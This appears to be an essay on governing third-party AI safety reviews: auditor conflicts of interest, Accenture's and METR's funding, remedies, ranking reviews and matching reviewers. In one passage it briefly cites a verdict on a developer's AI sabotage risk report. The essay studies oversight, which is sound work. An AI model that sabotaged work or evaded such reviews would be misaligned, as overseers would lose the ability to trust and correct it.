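- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per factory in the first year, which covered a proper audit and a small margin.
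- Independent technical staff repeated the measurements from a random 20% of audit visits, usually within days.
- In the second year, the fund ranked auditors by accuracy and paid the three groups 35,000, 40,000 and 52,500 rupees.

Auditors knew from the start that someone might check their work, though in the first year the researchers didn't specify a penalty for poor results. More auditors volunteered than the reformed scheme could use.

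#### What happened

Auditors in the old scheme reported a suspicious number of readings just within the legal limit. For particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, they reported 73% of readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, while back-checks found 19% in that range. In the reformed scheme, auditors reported 39% of readings in that range and back-checks found 14%. The reform therefore greatly reduced false reporting but did not end it.

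According to Ethical Systems' *Ameliorating Conflicts of Interest and Corruption in Auditing*, auditors under the old scheme reported that 7% of factories exceeded the particulate limit, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the reformed scheme were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at both groups of factories and also found lower pollutant concentrations at those in the reformed scheme. This makes the result much more convincing, because if only the reports had changed, the auditors might have been telling the new paymaster what it wanted to hear.

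More inspections alone achieved less. In a separate part of the experiment, recently retired regulatory staff helped raise the number of government inspections from roughly two to four a year. Inspectors reported more violations, but preliminary results showed no statistically significant fall in pollution. Duflo and colleagues think this was because several more steps still had to follow an inspection before any penalty.

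#### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and back-checks, because factories in the reformed scheme got all three together. Their auditors also earned nearly twice the average price reported in the old scheme, so some may have improved because they could afford to take the measurements. The effect of the accuracy bonus, which came a year later, is also hard to isolate, because auditors had by then had a year to learn that the back-checks were real.

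Testing every combination of the three main changes would take eight groups (2 × 2 × 2). With 473 factories, each group would have only about 59, and fewer if higher pay or the bonus were also tested separately.

The parts probably support each other. An auditor who is paid centrally but never back-checked has no reason to please the factory, yet could still take the fee without doing the work. If back-checks were the only change, an honest auditor might still lose the client. In the inequality, random assignment and central payment reduce d, and back-checks increase q.

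#### Would it work for AI?

A second inspector can measure the same chimney within a week and compare the numbers. Many safety claims can't be measured this way, and two good reviewers may honestly disagree about them. Paying AI reviewers for agreeing with a second reviewer could also teach them to predict that reviewer's opinion. A bonus for agreement is safer for factual checks, such as whether a developer's reported test scores match its records.

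Back-checks also take more of the reviewer pool's time in AI. By the rough demand estimate given earlier, work other than embedded assessments takes 204 reviewer-months a year. Repeating a fifth of it in full would take about 41 reviewer-months, or a tenth of the estimated supply. Repeating only the two or three most important judgements in each sampled review would take much less time.

Even so, the checks could greatly change firms' incentives. In the invented example above, suppose an organiser back-checked a random 20% of reviews and always recognised leniency. The chance of exposure would rise from 10% to 28%. Leniency would then be profitable only for a firm that earned more than 41% of its profit from one developer, compared with 20% without the checks.

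Gujarat also had more willing auditors than the experiment needed. Random assignment would be harder in AI, where only one or two teams may be suitable for a particular review.

### Accenture and METR

Anthropic's two best-known embedded evaluators have different sources of money, but both want something from the company.

#### Anthropic pays Accenture

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* announced embedded evaluation work with Accenture's Faculty. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly but thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

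Anthropic's spending would be a tiny share of Accenture's revenue. Accenture's revenue for the quarter ending in May 2026 was $18.72 billion, according to ABC Money's *Accenture-Anthropic Deal Puts $1bn Each Behind AI Safety* (2026). If Anthropic spent its whole $1 billion on Accenture's services in equal yearly amounts, each year's spending would be about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue at that quarter's rate. By DeAngelo's argument, Accenture should have little reason to risk its reputation for such a client.

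This may be too reassuring. Faculty is much smaller than Accenture, and the contract could matter a great deal to the people running it. Accenture and Anthropic also have a partnership from December 2025, under which they planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, TechInformed reports. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, adds that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A harsh safety review could therefore strain a business relationship much larger than the evaluation contract.

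Accenture's share price rose 6.65% in the 24 hours around the announcement, according to ABC Money, which suggests that investors valued the deal for more than its fees. Based on the company's reported profit and earnings per share, the rise added about $7.5 billion to its market value. One day's price is weak evidence because other news may have contributed, but Accenture has reason to care about its standing with Anthropic beyond the review contract.

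On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter arguing that independent evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers. Accenture does not appear to meet that condition. The signatories also opposed payment that depends on the findings, but this is a limited safeguard because an evaluator's chance of another contract can still depend on what it reports, even if its fee is fixed.

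Accenture's agreement with Anthropic is not exclusive, so it can sell similar reviews to other developers. Selling to them would make it less dependent on Anthropic, but its own $1 billion investment gives it another reason to want repeat business. If few other developers hire Accenture, it will need Anthropic to keep using the staff and tools that Accenture has paid for.

#### METR takes no fees but needs access

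According to The Straits Times, METR says it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives. If METR followed this policy, OpenAI did not pay it to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. METR also planned to fund its embedded work at Anthropic itself. It can therefore publish a harsh report without losing a fee.

METR could still lose access to developers' models. That access helps it recruit researchers, who join partly to study systems that outsiders cannot see, and it may also bring in more donations. Developers also let METR use their models for free, which can be worth a lot.

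The inequality still applies if F stands for access instead of profit. Donations help because they would continue for a while if one developer shut METR out. But METR could not do some of its planned work without access to that developer's models, which no donor could replace.

Donors can also have conflicts of interest. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. As reported, METR's policy mentions companies and executives but not investors. A donor with a large stake in Anthropic could in principle profit from a mild report without working there. Publishing the names of major donors and their holdings would let outsiders judge how serious these conflicts are.

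METR seems to meet the financial independence requirement in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) better than Accenture does. Neither is operationally independent while Anthropic can decide whether its evaluations continue. A contract guaranteeing two years of access, with narrow grounds for ending it early, would at least prevent Anthropic from removing an evaluator soon after a bad report.

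### Remedies and their costs

The available remedies change different parts of the incentive, and some would make reviewers scarcer:

| Remedy | What it changes | Effect on the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | The developer no longer pays the firm directly | Could pay for more reviewers |
| Public funding | The same | Could add reviewers if salaries are high enough |
| Random assignment | The developer can't reward leniency with the next job | Needs several suitable firms |
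| Disclosure | Outsiders can look for bias | Little effect |
| Limit on income from one developer | The firm has more to lose elsewhere | Excludes new and specialised firms |
| Rules on shares and job moves | Reviewers have less to gain personally | Excludes some experienced people |

#### Pooled and public money

Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund into which each leading developer would pay about 0.05% of what it invests in general-purpose AI, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, partly to avoid antitrust problems when competitors share costs. The nonprofit would also choose and pay the evaluators.

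At $10 million each, five developers would contribute $50 million a year. The 444 reviewer-months of demand estimated earlier would cost about $18 million at $2,000 a day, or $36 million at $4,000, before overheads. Finding reviewers would then be a bigger problem than paying them.

Developers would still influence a fund that they could leave at any time. Although they compete with one another, they might all prefer lenient reviewers. Evaluation firms would also depend on the fund as their single large customer, and would try to please whoever ran it. Requiring developers by law to contribute and giving them less than a majority of board seats would reduce these problems.

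Paying evaluators from a central fund does not guarantee them access either. Koivula and Tlaie therefore propose giving evaluators a protected way to report interference and penalizing companies that retaliate. Without these measures, a developer could respond to a harsh review by giving the fund's next evaluator fewer documents.

Public funding is in principle the more complete remedy, because a government can provide both money and legal powers. But public institutes may struggle to pay enough, and a government that wants its country's developers to succeed may not welcome bad news about them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has also warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. Governments could divide the money among several institutions so that no single one decides what counts as safe.

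#### Random assignment and disclosure

Random assignment prevents developers from choosing lenient firms, so firms can't win their next job by being lenient. Developers may object to showing secrets to a firm they did not choose. The rules could let them reject firms for specific reasons, such as poor security or work for a competitor, before the draw but not after it. If a developer can remove half the firms without giving a reason, random assignment loses much of its value.

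Disclosure is the easiest remedy to adopt. A review could state who chose and paid the firm, what share of its income came from the developer, what other business the two did together, and whether any reviewer owned shares in the developer or was discussing a job there. But readers would still have to guess how much these ties affected the verdict. Disclosure works better if somebody can act on it, for example by ordering a back-check whenever a firm earns more than a fifth of its income from the developer.

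#### Limits on income from one client

A strict limit on the share of income an evaluation firm can get from one client would suit large firms better than small ones. A firm whose only clients were five developers could not keep each of them below 15% of its income, and a new evaluator with one client would get all its income from that client. Accenture would easily meet the limit, despite its commercial ties to Anthropic.

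An organiser could phase the limit in over a new firm's first three years and count grants and unrelated work as other income. It would also need a separate rule on the firm's other business with the developer. That rule might exclude many big consultancies, which are among the few organisations that can recruit quickly.

#### Shares and cooling-off periods

Conflict-of-interest rules remove more reviewer time the more broadly they apply. Suppose 60 of the 200 technical staff in the earlier estimate own shares in a developer or recently worked for one. Excluding all 60 from every review would cut supply from 400 reviewer-months to 280, when demand is 444.

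A rule that bars them only from reviewing the developer they have ties to would take away far less reviewer time. Even if all 60 had ties to Anthropic, the other 140 could supply 280 reviewer-months, about three times Anthropic's share of demand, and the 60 could review the other four developers. The rule works less well for shareholders than for former employees, because someone with Anthropic shares might profit from a harsh review of OpenAI.

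Even a narrow rule can exclude a rare specialist, which is a good reason to ban only lead auditors from owning shares, as Brundage and colleagues propose.

Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave AI companies often have to wait before they can sell their shares. A ban on reviewers owning shares would exclude these people during that period, even if they wanted to sell.

To keep hopes of a future job from influencing a review, a reviewer might agree to a cooling-off period, such as not joining a developer for a year after assessing it. This is a minor restriction for someone who reviews only one developer, but someone who reviews all five in a year could not work for any of them the next year. Some engineers would then refuse to become reviewers. An institution could reduce this problem by applying the rule only to people who wrote or approved a verdict, and not to a specialist who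 spent two days checking a laboratory protocol.

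## Which reviews should come first, and who should do each one?

An organiser with too few reviewers should first choose the reviews where each hour of reviewer time is likely to prevent the most harm, then assign reviewers to those reviews together rather than one at a time. Nobody knows the chances and harms well enough to leave either step to a formula, but a rough calculation is still useful because it shows the organiser which guesses the decision depends on.

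### What an hour of review is worth

A review prevents harm only if the developer has drawn a wrong conclusion, the reviewers find the mistake, and their finding changes a decision, such as whether to release a model. The expected value of an hour of review is therefore:

chance that the conclusion is wrong × chance that the review finds this × chance that the finding changes a decision × harm avoided ÷ hours

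Suppose an organiser has 1,000 hours and three requests. The harm is in arbitrary units, since only the comparison matters:

| Request | Wrong | Found | Changes a decision | Harm | Hours | Expected value | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 10% | 50% | 60% | 1,000 | 600 | 30.0 | 0.050 |
| Minor update | 2% | 60% | 80% | 1,000 | 100 | 9.6 | 0.096 |
| Claim about automated AI research | 15% | 30% | 50% | 3,000 | 900 | 67.5 | 0.075 |

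These numbers are invented, but 900 hours is about what two people work in 11 weeks, which is how long METR spent on Anthropic's claim about automated research.

Reviewing the update and the research claim would use all 1,000 hours and have a combined value of 77.1. Reviewing the new model and the update would have a combined value of only 39.6 and leave 300 hours unused. The update has the highest value per hour, even though its conclusion is very probably right, because checking it takes so few hours.

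Working down the list by value per hour doesn't always give the best total. With 900 hours, an organiser who started with the update would not have enough time left for the research claim and would have to take the new model, for a total of 39.6, while the research claim alone is worth 67.5. When there are only a few requests, the organiser can compare every combination that fits.

It is usually best to finish a review that is nearly done. If a team has spent 700 hours on the research claim and can't report anything until the review is complete, the remaining 200 hours are worth 0.34 each. Only a very serious incident would justify pulling that team away.

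#### How much depends on the guesses

Changing one number at a time can reverse the choice:

| Change | Best use of 1,000 hours | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | Research claim and update | 77.1 |
| New model's conclusion has a 20% chance of being wrong | Research claim and update | 77.1 |
| New model's conclusion has a 30% chance of being wrong | New model and update | 99.6 |
| Harm from the research claim is 1,000 | New model and update | 39.6 |
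| Reviewers have a 10% chance of finding a mistake in the research claim | New model and update | 39.6 |
| Reviewing the research claim takes 950 hours | Research claim alone | 67.5 |

The research claim keeps its place only if the harm at stake is at least a third greater than for the new model. Nobody can estimate such harms that precisely, so the organiser could ask three people to fill in the numbers separately and check whether they choose the same reviews. None of them should work for the developer or for a firm that hopes to be hired for the reviews.

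An organiser who followed the formula literally would also reward uncooperative developers. If a developer withholds documents, reviewers are less likely to find a mistake, so the review looks less worthwhile and the reviewers go elsewhere. To avoid this, the organiser should rank requests as if every developer gave normal access. If a developer then refuses that access, the organiser can publish the refusal and move on to the next request.

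#### Stopping a review early

Reviewers often find the most obvious mistakes first. Suppose they have a 20% chance of finding a mistake in the research claim during the first 450 hours, and the next 450 hours add only 10 percentage points. For the new model, suppose the first 300 hours give a 35% chance and the next 300 add 15 points. The best plan is then to spend 600 hours on the research claim, 300 on the new model and 100 on the update, for a total of 83.1, which is 8% more than finishing two reviews and skipping the third.

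This works only if the early hours are productive. A team that spends its first 200 hours learning how a developer's systems work accomplishes little if it stops soon afterwards.

### Simpler rules

Most organisers will want a rule that doesn't require five guesses per request. If the new model's developer asked first, some simple rules would give these results:

| Rule | Reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|
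| First come, first served | New model and update | 39.6 |
| Random order | Varies | 58.4 on average |
| Greatest harm first | Research claim and update | 77.1 |
| Best total from the formula | Research claim and update | 77.1 |

First come, first served is easy to defend, and developers can't complain of favouritism. However, a developer can get more than its share of the reviewers by booking early. The rule also ignores deadlines. A review is much less likely to change the decision to release a model once the model is out, so a request that arrives late may still need to go first.

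#### Risk tiers

A tier system sorts requests into a few broad groups and is less sensitive to small errors in the guesses. In 2023, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues proposed one in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*. A consortium would class each planned model as "frontier" or "fringe", mainly by the computing power its developer would use to train it. For frontier models, evaluators would need to keep trying to provoke dangerous behaviour that nobody had predicted. Fringe models, which resemble systems that evaluators already understand, would face equally strict tests but would not need this search. As the frontier advanced, older frontier models would become fringe models.

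If models were sorted by computing power, the best evaluators could concentrate on frontier models and leave the rest to larger testing companies, or perhaps to software. This would be a good use of scarce experts, but computing power alone is a poor guide to which reviews matter. A developer can make a model more dangerous without retraining it, by giving it new tools. A claim about automated research concerns the whole company rather than a single model, so it doesn't fit into either class.

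#### Reviews triggered by an event

A developer can also promise to commission a review when a model crosses a capability threshold. This saves work while models are clearly below the threshold. But the developer usually decides whether a model has crossed it, and if the developer wrongly concludes that the model hasn't, no review takes place to catch the mistake. The trigger should therefore be set well below the threshold, or depend on something outsiders can measure.

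Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state their assumptions and expire automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. Organisers could use these expiries to decide when a new review is needed. For example, METR's 2025 verdict on Anthropic's sabotage report depended partly on Opus 4 being unreliable at long, complex tasks. If there were evidence that a newer model was reliable at them, the old verdict could not cover that model. For things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, Brundage and colleagues recommend deep reviews at regular intervals instead.

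#### Random checks

Under any of these rules, a developer might avoid a review by calling a major change minor. Random checks make this riskier. Suppose a developer announces 20 minor updates a year and the organiser checks two at random. The developer has a 10% chance of being caught if it mislabelled one update, and a 45% chance if it mislabelled five.

Random checks also improve the guesses in the formula. If 20 checks find two wrong conclusions, the best estimate of the error rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. The organiser would need several years of checks to narrow it much.

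A sensible combination would be to order reviews by tier, rank those in the top tier by value per hour, and keep perhaps a tenth of the hours for random checks. Most random checks would find nothing, so they would look wasteful in most years.

### Matching reviewers to reviews

Once the organiser has chosen the reviews, somebody has to do each one. Suppose there is one biology review and one cyber security review, and each reviewer has time for only one. A score is the chance that the reviewer would find a serious mistake if there were one:

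| | Biology | Cyber security |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Reviewer B | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Giving A the cyber security review and B the biology review produces a total score of 1.6. Swapping them produces only 1.2, even though A's 0.9 for biology is the best match available. This is because A is only slightly better than B at biology but far better at cyber security.

Mathematicians call this the assignment problem. If *s* is the score of a reviewer for a review, and *x* is 1 if that reviewer does it and 0 otherwise, the organiser chooses the *x* values that make the sum of all *s* × *x* as large as possible, subject to some limits:

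- each review gets the number of reviewers it needs
- no reviewer gets more work than he or she has time for
- *x* is 0 wherever a reviewer has a conflict of interest or lacks a necessary clearance

Six reviewers can share out six reviews in 720 ways, which a computer can check instantly. Standard methods solve much larger cases.

If some reviews matter more than others, the organiser should multiply each score by the importance of that review. In the example, A should switch to biology only if the biology review matters more than five times as much as the cyber security review.

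#### What the limits cost

Suppose B owns shares in the developer whose biology claim needs a review. B must then take the cyber security review, and the total falls from 1.6 to 1.2. If the organiser hires a contractor who scores 0.7 on cyber security, A can do biology and the total returns to 1.6. Without B's conflict, the same contractor would add nothing. An organiser can therefore use the assignment problem, but not an average day rate, to see which specialist is worth contracting this month.

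The assignment with the highest total can also include a very bad match. Suppose instead that A scores 0.9 on biology and 0.6 on cyber security, while B scores 0.5 and 0.3. Assigning A to biology and B to cyber security gives the highest total, 1.2, but B has only a 30% chance of finding a mistake in cyber security. Swapping them gives 1.1, and neither review falls below 0.5. If a missed mistake in either field could be catastrophic, the swap is probably worth the slightly lower total.

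#### Who is able, and who is suitable?

Thurnherr and colleagues suggest a similar way to decide who should develop an evaluation. They first ask who has the skills, clearance, money and model access that the job needs. Among these candidates, they look for whoever is fast and independent enough. If nobody capable is independent, they ask whether a public body could at least detect poor work.

They conclude that government institutes should develop tests of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because such tests may require secret information and deep access to the model. They would fund several outside organisations to develop tests of whether a model helps people use unclassified biology. Developing a test differs from reviewing one, but a reviewer of the weapons test would probably need much the same clearance.

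Organisers have to vet reviewers before matching them to evaluations. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (2025) documents 94 fake reviewer profiles. Dishonest researchers signed up under other people's names, tried to get assigned their own papers, and praised them in reviews. The platform had verified an email address for all 94 profiles. Frontier AI reviewers mostly know one another, so impersonation is less likely, but the risk will grow as organisers hire strangers from long lists of contractors.

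### What conferences have learned about matching

Large computer science conferences have spent years studying how to assign thousands of papers to reviewers. *RATE* (2026) describes the usual process, in which software estimates how well each reviewer fits each paper, then assigns the papers within workload limits. The estimates can use reviewers' preferences, the text of their past papers, or links such as citations and joint publications.

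#### How good is the software?

*A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem* (Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues, 2023) tested whether common algorithms could tell which of two papers a researcher was better qualified to review. It used 477 ratings from 58 researchers, who scored their own expertise on papers they had read. The algorithms were wrong 12% to 30% of the time in easy cases. When the researcher knew both subjects well, the algorithms were wrong 36% to 43% of the time, not much better than tossing a coin. The researchers had been encouraged to include papers that might fool the software, so ordinary error rates may be lower.

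People may not assign reviewers much better than software does. *Who is a Better Matchmaker?* (Xi, Pi and colleagues, 2025) compared how software and human organisers assigned judges at a Harvard startup competition. Judges rated how well 309 assignments suited them, without knowing whether a person or the software had made each one. The human matches averaged 3.94 out of 5 and the software's 3.90, a difference that was not statistically significant. The software took several hours, while the organisers had needed a week.

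That saving matters less in frontier AI. The Harvard competition had 231 judges and 101 companies, or more than 23,000 possible pairs. An organiser with 20 reviewers and ten reviews to assign has 200 possible pairs and probably knows every reviewer personally. Reviewers who mostly do confidential work also have few publications for software to analyse.

Newer systems try to match reviewers on more than the wording of papers. *Beyond Paper-to-Paper* (2026) uses language models to build a structured profile of each reviewer's expertise, then scores the best candidates against explicit criteria. An AI organiser could keep similar profiles by hand and add each reviewer's results from back-checks and tests with planted errors. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, considers matching reviewers more appropriate for AI than reviewing, because experts still make the judgement. It also warns that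 shared keywords can mislead in fields that cross disciplines. AI safety is one such field, and a biologist who has published on language models may never have tested one for dangerous capabilities.

#### Assigning reviewers partly at random

Some conferences have found groups of reviewers who conspired to get assigned one another's papers and praise them. In response, organisers began to limit the chance that any reviewer is assigned any particular paper. With a limit of 50%, a reviewer can't rely on being assigned a conspirator's paper.

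*Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) measured how randomising assignments affects reviewers' expertise. It used data from a workshop with 95 papers and a conference with 8,450, both of which had capped the probability of any reviewer-paper pairing at about 50%. Because chance had produced some unusual pairings, the researchers could estimate the results of other assignment rules. Randomisation reduced expertise only slightly, and giving more weight to the text of reviewers' past papers increased it. At the workshop, that meant giving less weight to which papers reviewers said they wanted, which suggests that organisers should not let reviewers simply pick their favourite jobs.

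Saveski and colleagues relied on reviewers' own reports of their expertise, so their study doesn't show whether randomly assigned reviewers missed more errors. Random assignment would also do much more harm in a small pool, because large conferences have many nearly equal reviewers for most papers, while some AI reviews have only one suitable person. In the first example, a coin toss between A and B gives an average total of 1.4 instead of 1.6, a loss of an eighth.

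Random assignment prevented factories in Gujarat from choosing lenient auditors. It also lets organisers compare assignment policies at low cost, as *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (2023) points out, which is useful in a field with so little evidence. An organiser of AI evaluations who had two equally good candidates, one salaried and one contracted, could toss a coin to choose between them and record how well each review held up later. After enough reviews, these records would be better evidence about the two forms of employment than anything now available.

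### When is a second reviewer worth the hours?

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice sent about a tenth of its papers to two separate panels. In 2014, the panels disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26% (Cortes and Lawrence, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). In 2021, they disagreed on 203 of 882, or 23% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). Panels that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on about 35%. In 2021, one panel would have rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted.

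Much of this disagreement was a matter of taste. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after adjusting for each reviewer's generosity, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions the other reviewers did not share. Unlike a safety review, a conference also has to choose between many decent papers. If borderline decisions count as agreement, the 2021 panels disagreed on only 16% of papers.

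Other disagreements matter more for AI reviews. Beygelzimer and colleagues learned from the people in charge of the panels that in some cases one panel had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof or a flawed method, that the other had missed. One panel also flagged 23 papers for possible ethical concerns and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Either all 42 flagged papers deserved a flag and each panel missed nearly half of them, or some of the flags were false alarms.

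#### Comparing a second review with a first one

A second review competes for hours with the first review of something else, and the same formula covers both. For the research claim, one reviewer team has a 30% chance of finding a mistake. Two independent teams have a 51% chance (1 − 0.7²), so the second team adds 21 percentage points:

| Work | Chance of finding a mistake | Hours | Value per hour |
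|---|---|---|---|
| Second review of the research claim | Rises from 30% to 51% | 900 | 0.053 |
| First review of the new model | Rises from 0% to 50% | 600 | 0.050 |
| Second review of the update | Rises from 60% to 84% | 100 | 0.038 |
| Second review of the new model | Rises from 50% to 75% | 600 | 0.025 |

A second research review is worth slightly more per hour than a first review of the new model, assuming the two research review teams miss different mistakes. If the second team would find less than about 29% of the mistakes the first team missed, the new model should come first. Teams from the same firm, with the same training and test software, could easily find less than that.

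A short second opinion is often a better use of time. Suppose a second expert spends 90 hours on the few judgements that the conclusion depends on, and has a 10% chance of catching a mistake that the first team missed. That is worth 0.175 per hour, more than any other work in the example. The expert should write down a verdict before seeing the first team's, since people tend to stick to opinions they have already formed. Respondents conceded that the other panel had been right in only 7% of the answers that Beygelzimer and colleagues received.

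The organiser also needs a rule for disagreements between reviewers. NeurIPS accepted a paper if either panel wanted it, unless somebody had found a fatal flaw. In 2021 it rejected four papers for such flaws after one panel had accepted them. For a safety claim, one credible, serious objection should be enough to delay the conclusion until the developer has answered it.

### Who should hold the power to assign?

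At present, developers and evaluation firms mostly settle assignments between themselves. Each of the possible organisers has something the others lack:

| Organiser | Advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows its models and release dates | Chooses lenient reviewers |
| Evaluation firm | Knows its reviewers' strengths | Sees only its own staff and wants to keep its access |
| Public body | Can have legal powers and access to secret information | Moves slowly and may protect its country's developers |
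| Shared clearing house | Sees requests and free reviewers across the field | Has no power over developers that ignore it |

Letting developers choose their own reviewers would waste reviewers' time, even if the developers acted in good faith. In the example with A and B, a developer with a biology claim would ask for A, the best biologist available. The developer with the cyber security claim would then be left with B, and the total would be 1.2. Neither developer could see that swapping reviewers would raise the total to 1.6.

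An evaluation firm can avoid this among its own staff, but not if A and B work for different firms. Separate firms may also duplicate one another's work. Gruetzemacher and colleagues worry that half the firms could end up studying deception while nobody examines some other serious risk.

#### A clearing house

The proposed consortium would decide which evaluators examine each frontier model, based on the evaluators' strengths. It would also accredit evaluators for particular kinds of risk and set prices that give firms a reason to cover unpopular subjects. If there were too few evaluators, it would help find academics to fill the gaps.

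Parts of this proposal would be hard to carry out. The consortium would ideally hide evaluators' identities from developers, so that developers could not deny them future work over a harsh verdict. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that this may be unrealistic in a field where people know each other. Anonymity is also incompatible with embedded reviewers, who must work in the developer's office. Fixed prices could break antitrust law, which is why the proposal mentions a possible exemption. A clearing house would also need excellent security, because it would know when every developer planned to release its next model.

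Developers would be able to join the consortium, which creates another conflict. One option in the proposal is to bar members with conflicts of interest from voting on decisions or standards. This seems essential if the consortium decides who reviews whom.

#### Dividing the job

A clearing house and the review firms could share these decisions. The clearing house could set the order of reviews and choose a firm for each one, because it has information about the whole field. The firm could then choose the individual reviewers, because it knows what each is good at and who is exhausted. The developer could object to a firm on narrow grounds but could not choose the replacement.

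A public body could make developers take part. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies negotiate access to models on behalf of outside evaluators. A firm would then have less need to stay on good terms with a developer to get access. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw accreditation. This nonprofit could also inspect the clearing house's decisions, for example to see whether one firm kept getting the easy reviews.

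As a much smaller first step, METR, Apollo, SecureBio and the public institutes could keep a shared calendar of when their specialists are free, without naming any unreleased model. Developers would still choose their reviewers, but an organization with no free biologist could refer a developer to another that had one. After a year, the calendar would also show how often two developers had wanted the same person in the same week, and therefore how much a clearing house with real power could help.
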